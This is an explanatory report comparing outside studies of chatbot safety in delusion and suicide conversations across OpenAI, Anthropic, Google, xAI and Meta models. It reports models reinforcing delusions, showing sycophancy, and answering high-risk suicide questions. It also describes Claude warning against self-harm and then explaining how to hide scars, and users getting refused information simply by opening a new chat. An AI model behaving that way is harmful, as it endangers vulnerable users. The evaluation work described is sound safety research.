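The test included only 14 conversations for each model in the app, so the 95% interval for the drop in negative behaviours is wide, from roughly 2 to 8 points. GPT-5 was therefore almost certainly better on these scenarios, as OpenAI claimed. The fall in delusion reinforcement is larger than the 39% reduction in undesired responses that OpenAI's clinicians found for psychosis and mania. But these scores also reflect how strong and frequent the faults in a reply are, so they can fall further than the share of bad replies.

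The two assistants often disagreed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 across all behaviours and only 0.13 for harmful advice. The main results were the same with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's.

GPT-5 referred users to help barely more or less often overall than GPT-4o, but the timing differed. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer because the simulated users could become more deluded over time. A test of only the first few messages would not have shown this difference and might have favoured GPT-4o.

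### The endpoint that changed in autumn 2025

The researchers' results for one API endpoint support OpenAI's largest claim. OpenAI's documentation says this endpoint provides the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT. In mid-August 2025, Spiral-Bench's results for the 14 prompts showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By early October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

OpenAI's before-and-after scores cover almost the same period, from 15 August to 3 October, and its mental health score rose from 27% to 92%. A change in the test is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the GPT-4o endpoint produced about the same results both times, with GPT-5 as the grader. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* doesn't attribute the reversal to a particular update, and 14 conversations are too few for a precise estimate. Still, outside researchers found a large improvement in this kind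 of conversation at about the time OpenAI says it made one.

This also helps reconcile CCDH's result with the app test, since both can be right if CCDH used a version from before October. The researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same evidence, which is that if a model can change this much under the same name, a safety test may describe a product users no longer have.

### Replaying conversations that harmed people

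Simulated users may be unlike real people who are losing touch with reality. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) selected 589 excerpts, each up to about 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by feeding their delusions. After each user message, the tested model wrote one reply to the original conversation up to that point, as in Anthropic's prefilling test. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

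GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%, a relative reduction of 69%. Behaviour that presents the chatbot as a friend or partner fell by the same proportion, from 36.0% to 11.1%. These results support OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle delusions and emotional attachment better than GPT-4o.

These results don't conflict with the rise in emotional reliance failures that OpenAI found in live traffic after GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.4 can be much better than GPT-4o and still worse than GPT-5.2.

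GPT-4o was a particularly bad starting point for comparison. The older GPT-4 Turbo did better, showing delusional behaviour in 32.3% of its replies, and the reduction measured from that model is 52%. Sycophancy rose from about 21% in GPT-4 Turbo to 35.5% in GPT-4o, then returned to roughly 21% in GPT-5.4. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of US patient records, also notes a high number of cases after GPT-4o's release, though its design could not show that the model caused them.

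Moore and colleagues also measured how much the choice of conversations can distort a comparison. In the original excerpts, 86.2% of the chatbot's replies were delusional. When GPT-4o answered the same messages in the test, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, a relative reduction of 42%, even though GPT-4o had also written the replies in at least 64% of the original excerpts. The researchers expected a drop because they had picked harmful conversations. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts or memories that were missing from the test.

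A developer that compared GPT-5.4 with the original replies could have reported a reduction of 82%. Comparing it with new replies from GPT-4o gives a fairer figure of 69%. Even that may be somewhat too high, because the excerpts still over-represent situations that GPT-4o handles badly.

The judge agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time. With only 18 participants, one unusual person could influence the results, but every highlighted comparison kept its direction when the researchers left out each participant in turn. OpenAI and Google supported the study.

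### Refusing to help with harm and trying to prevent it

GPT-5.4 encouraged or assisted harm in less than 1% of the relevant replies in *DelusionEval*. But when users expressed thoughts of suicide or violence, it tried to discourage harm in only 63.2% of its replies, though GPT-4 Turbo did so in 13.2%.

When Moore and colleagues lengthened conversations by adding 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI's claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations covered only requests for instructions, so it doesn't apply to this failure.

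Tests of smaller models point to a similar gap between recognising danger and responding well. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, scoring their responses out of 10. In mental health scenarios, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on crisis detection (8.95 against 8.03) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, its advice score was 7.64, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. Because GPT-5-mini is a small model, these differences may reflect its size as well as its generation.

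*Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared two models closer in size, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, and found that GPT-5-nano responded significantly more safely to mental health crises. Its replies were still harmful or inappropriate in 1.2% of cases involving suicidal thoughts, 1.7% involving self-harm and 5.3% involving risk-taking behaviour. Neither study tested the version of GPT-5 that most people used in ChatGPT.

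Recognition of suicide risk had also improved in earlier chatbots. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 predicted suicide risk less well than professionals. ChatGPT-4 estimated the probability of an attempt about as well as professionals but overestimated suicidal thoughts.

### Thirty messages from a user developing psychosis

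Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest outside comparison for Claude in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. In November and December 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The scripted user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and gradually went from describing odd experiences to expressing psychotic beliefs, some about AI. The script didn't adapt to the models' replies.

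Four trained psychology students rated how the model framed the user's condition each day. "Clinical framing" began when the model treated the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem. The researchers called it stable once the model had kept to it firmly for three days in a row. They also counted the days when the model advised the user to spend less time with it or with chatbots in general.

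| Model | First clinical framing | Stable from | Days with advice to step away from chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | day 22 | day 25 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | day 7 | day 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | day 14 | day 24 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | day 21 | day 22 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | day 5 | day 10 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | never | never | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | day 6 | day 9 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | day 22 | day 27 | 1 |
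| Claude Haiku 4.5 | day 3 | day 5 | 28 |

Each model was tested in only one conversation, so a second run might give different numbers of days. But Claude improved by more than two weeks at all three sizes, which is unlikely to be luck. The result supports Anthropic's report that all three 4.5 models encouraged delusions much less than Opus 4.1, although a delay in days can't confirm a reduction of 70% to 85%.

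In this conversation, Opus 4.5 had only its own earlier replies to build on, and it recognised the problem early. In Anthropic's prefilling test for sycophancy, however, it corrected course in only 10% of cases. Its weakness may therefore mainly affect conversations that an older model has already led astray.

Haiku 4.5 reacted even sooner and would rank first on a scale that rewards only early recognition, but Sterna and colleagues considered its reaction premature. By the third message the user had reported only mild experiences, and a person who receives a psychiatric explanation that early may stop confiding in anyone. Anthropic's testers had also found Haiku 4.5 too forceful at times.

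The study found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant introduced a clinical explanation 15 days earlier than GPT-4o but took almost as long to settle on it. It then offered strong emotional support and never advised the user to step away from the chatbot. The raters agreed poorly on emotional support, so that finding is uncertain. The finding about advice to step away is better established, because a second coder agreed with 95% of the judgements sampled.

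### The API and the app

Developers and outsiders sometimes disagree because they test different systems under the same model name. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) distinguishes three layers of safety. The model has its own training, the API may add filters, and the consumer app can add further filters, a system prompt and other protections.

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues compared chatbots' API and website responses for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, putting each question to each chatbot 100 times through the API and 100 times through the public website. Mental health clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. A language model then classified the 30,000 responses and agreed with human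 coders on 96% of a sample.

For the six highest-risk questions, 24.8% of API responses gave a direct answer, compared with only 4.6% of website responses. These figures are averages, and the results differed widely between companies. The table gives the percentages calculated from the study's results for each question.

| Chatbot and model | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers on the website |
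|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 48.2% | 0% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3 Flash) | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama (Llama 4 Scout) | 16.7% | 0.2% |

Claude's website blocked every direct answer to these questions, although the API often gave one. ChatGPT's website did worse than its API, mostly because of a single question about firearms. There were only six questions, so that result may not hold for others. In the next risk category, ChatGPT was more cautious on the website, giving direct answers in 41% of cases, compared with 61% through the API.

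OpenAI's objection to CCDH's method is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that the app would have done better. The same objection applies to OpenAI's own Production Benchmarks, which leave out ChatGPT's other safeguards. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as much in the app as through the API, but GPT-5 did so more through the API.

Results can also be hard to compare when researchers repeat each other's work. *Beyond Simulations*, by the makers of a mental health chatbot called Ash, reused a published test of attempts to get around safety training. The original researchers had tested the ChatGPT product, but the new team tested GPT-4o through the API to treat all the models alike. That made sense for its own comparison, but a difference from the original result could come from either the product or the model.

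### New chats and teenage accounts

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Claude as a complete product. The non-profit, which reviews technology for families, created accounts for simulated users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. From January to 25 February 2026, it tested the app and website, using free and paid accounts, with Claude's memory on and off.

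Its findings on single conversations agree with Anthropic's good scores. Claude offered crisis resources, kept to its position when testers pushed back, and took earlier signs of distress into account. When one tester described serious symptoms of psychosis and refused help, Claude named the problem and didn't back down.

Opening a new chat often removed this protection. Testers who had mentioned suicidal thoughts could start again and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give, even with memory switched on. Anthropic's multi-turn test can't detect this because it scores each conversation separately. OpenAI's safety summaries, which it added to ChatGPT that May, address the same kind of gap.

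Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. It published examples and judgements but no failure rates, so readers can't tell from the review whether Claude had improved since its previous assessment in August 2024. The review does show that a user in crisis can easily get around the safeguards in a way that a high score in one long conversation doesn't reflect.

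### Different definitions of harm

Researchers also disagree about which replies are harmful. Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers but note that a direct answer can be the right one. When a user mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, ChatGPT's website answered directly in 95% of cases, while Grok's never did. A ranking based only on avoiding direct answers would put Grok first, even though it gave these users no advice.

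Outside researchers also object to chatbots trying to keep a conversation going. CCDH treated GPT-5's encouragement to continue as a danger, and Sterna and colleagues faulted GPT-5.1 for never telling the user to take a break. Common Sense Media criticised Claude for asking follow-up questions instead of handing the user over to human help. A reply that continues the conversation with empathy, as OpenAI prefers, could pass the company's automated grader and fail all three outside tests.

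These are partly questions of clinical judgement, and more testing won't settle them. Common Sense Media and CCDH do agree that a chatbot is at fault when it gives a warning and then provides the information it warned about. In one example, Claude cautioned a tester about self-harm and then explained how to hide the scars.

### Other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish crisis scores for successive models, so any trend in those scores covers only these two companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which collected evidence until early November 2025, described the companies below its top performers as far behind on basic transparency. The index assessed safety practices in general and did not check the crisis figures.

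Outside studies provide a little information about Google's models. In Sterna and colleagues' script, Gemini 2.5 Pro engaged with the user's beliefs for all 30 days without recognising a clinical problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised one on day 26, a small improvement but still later than GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues found that newer Gemini models did not reliably show less of the harmful behaviour.

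*DelusionEval* found that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in about 70% of its replies and encouraged or assisted harm in 11.6%, the highest rate of any model tested. In *Between Help and Harm*, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the largest share of inappropriate responses among five models. Neither study reports results for an earlier Grok or Llama model, so they can't show whether xAI's or Meta's chatbots are improving. None of the studies in this section tested Character.AI.
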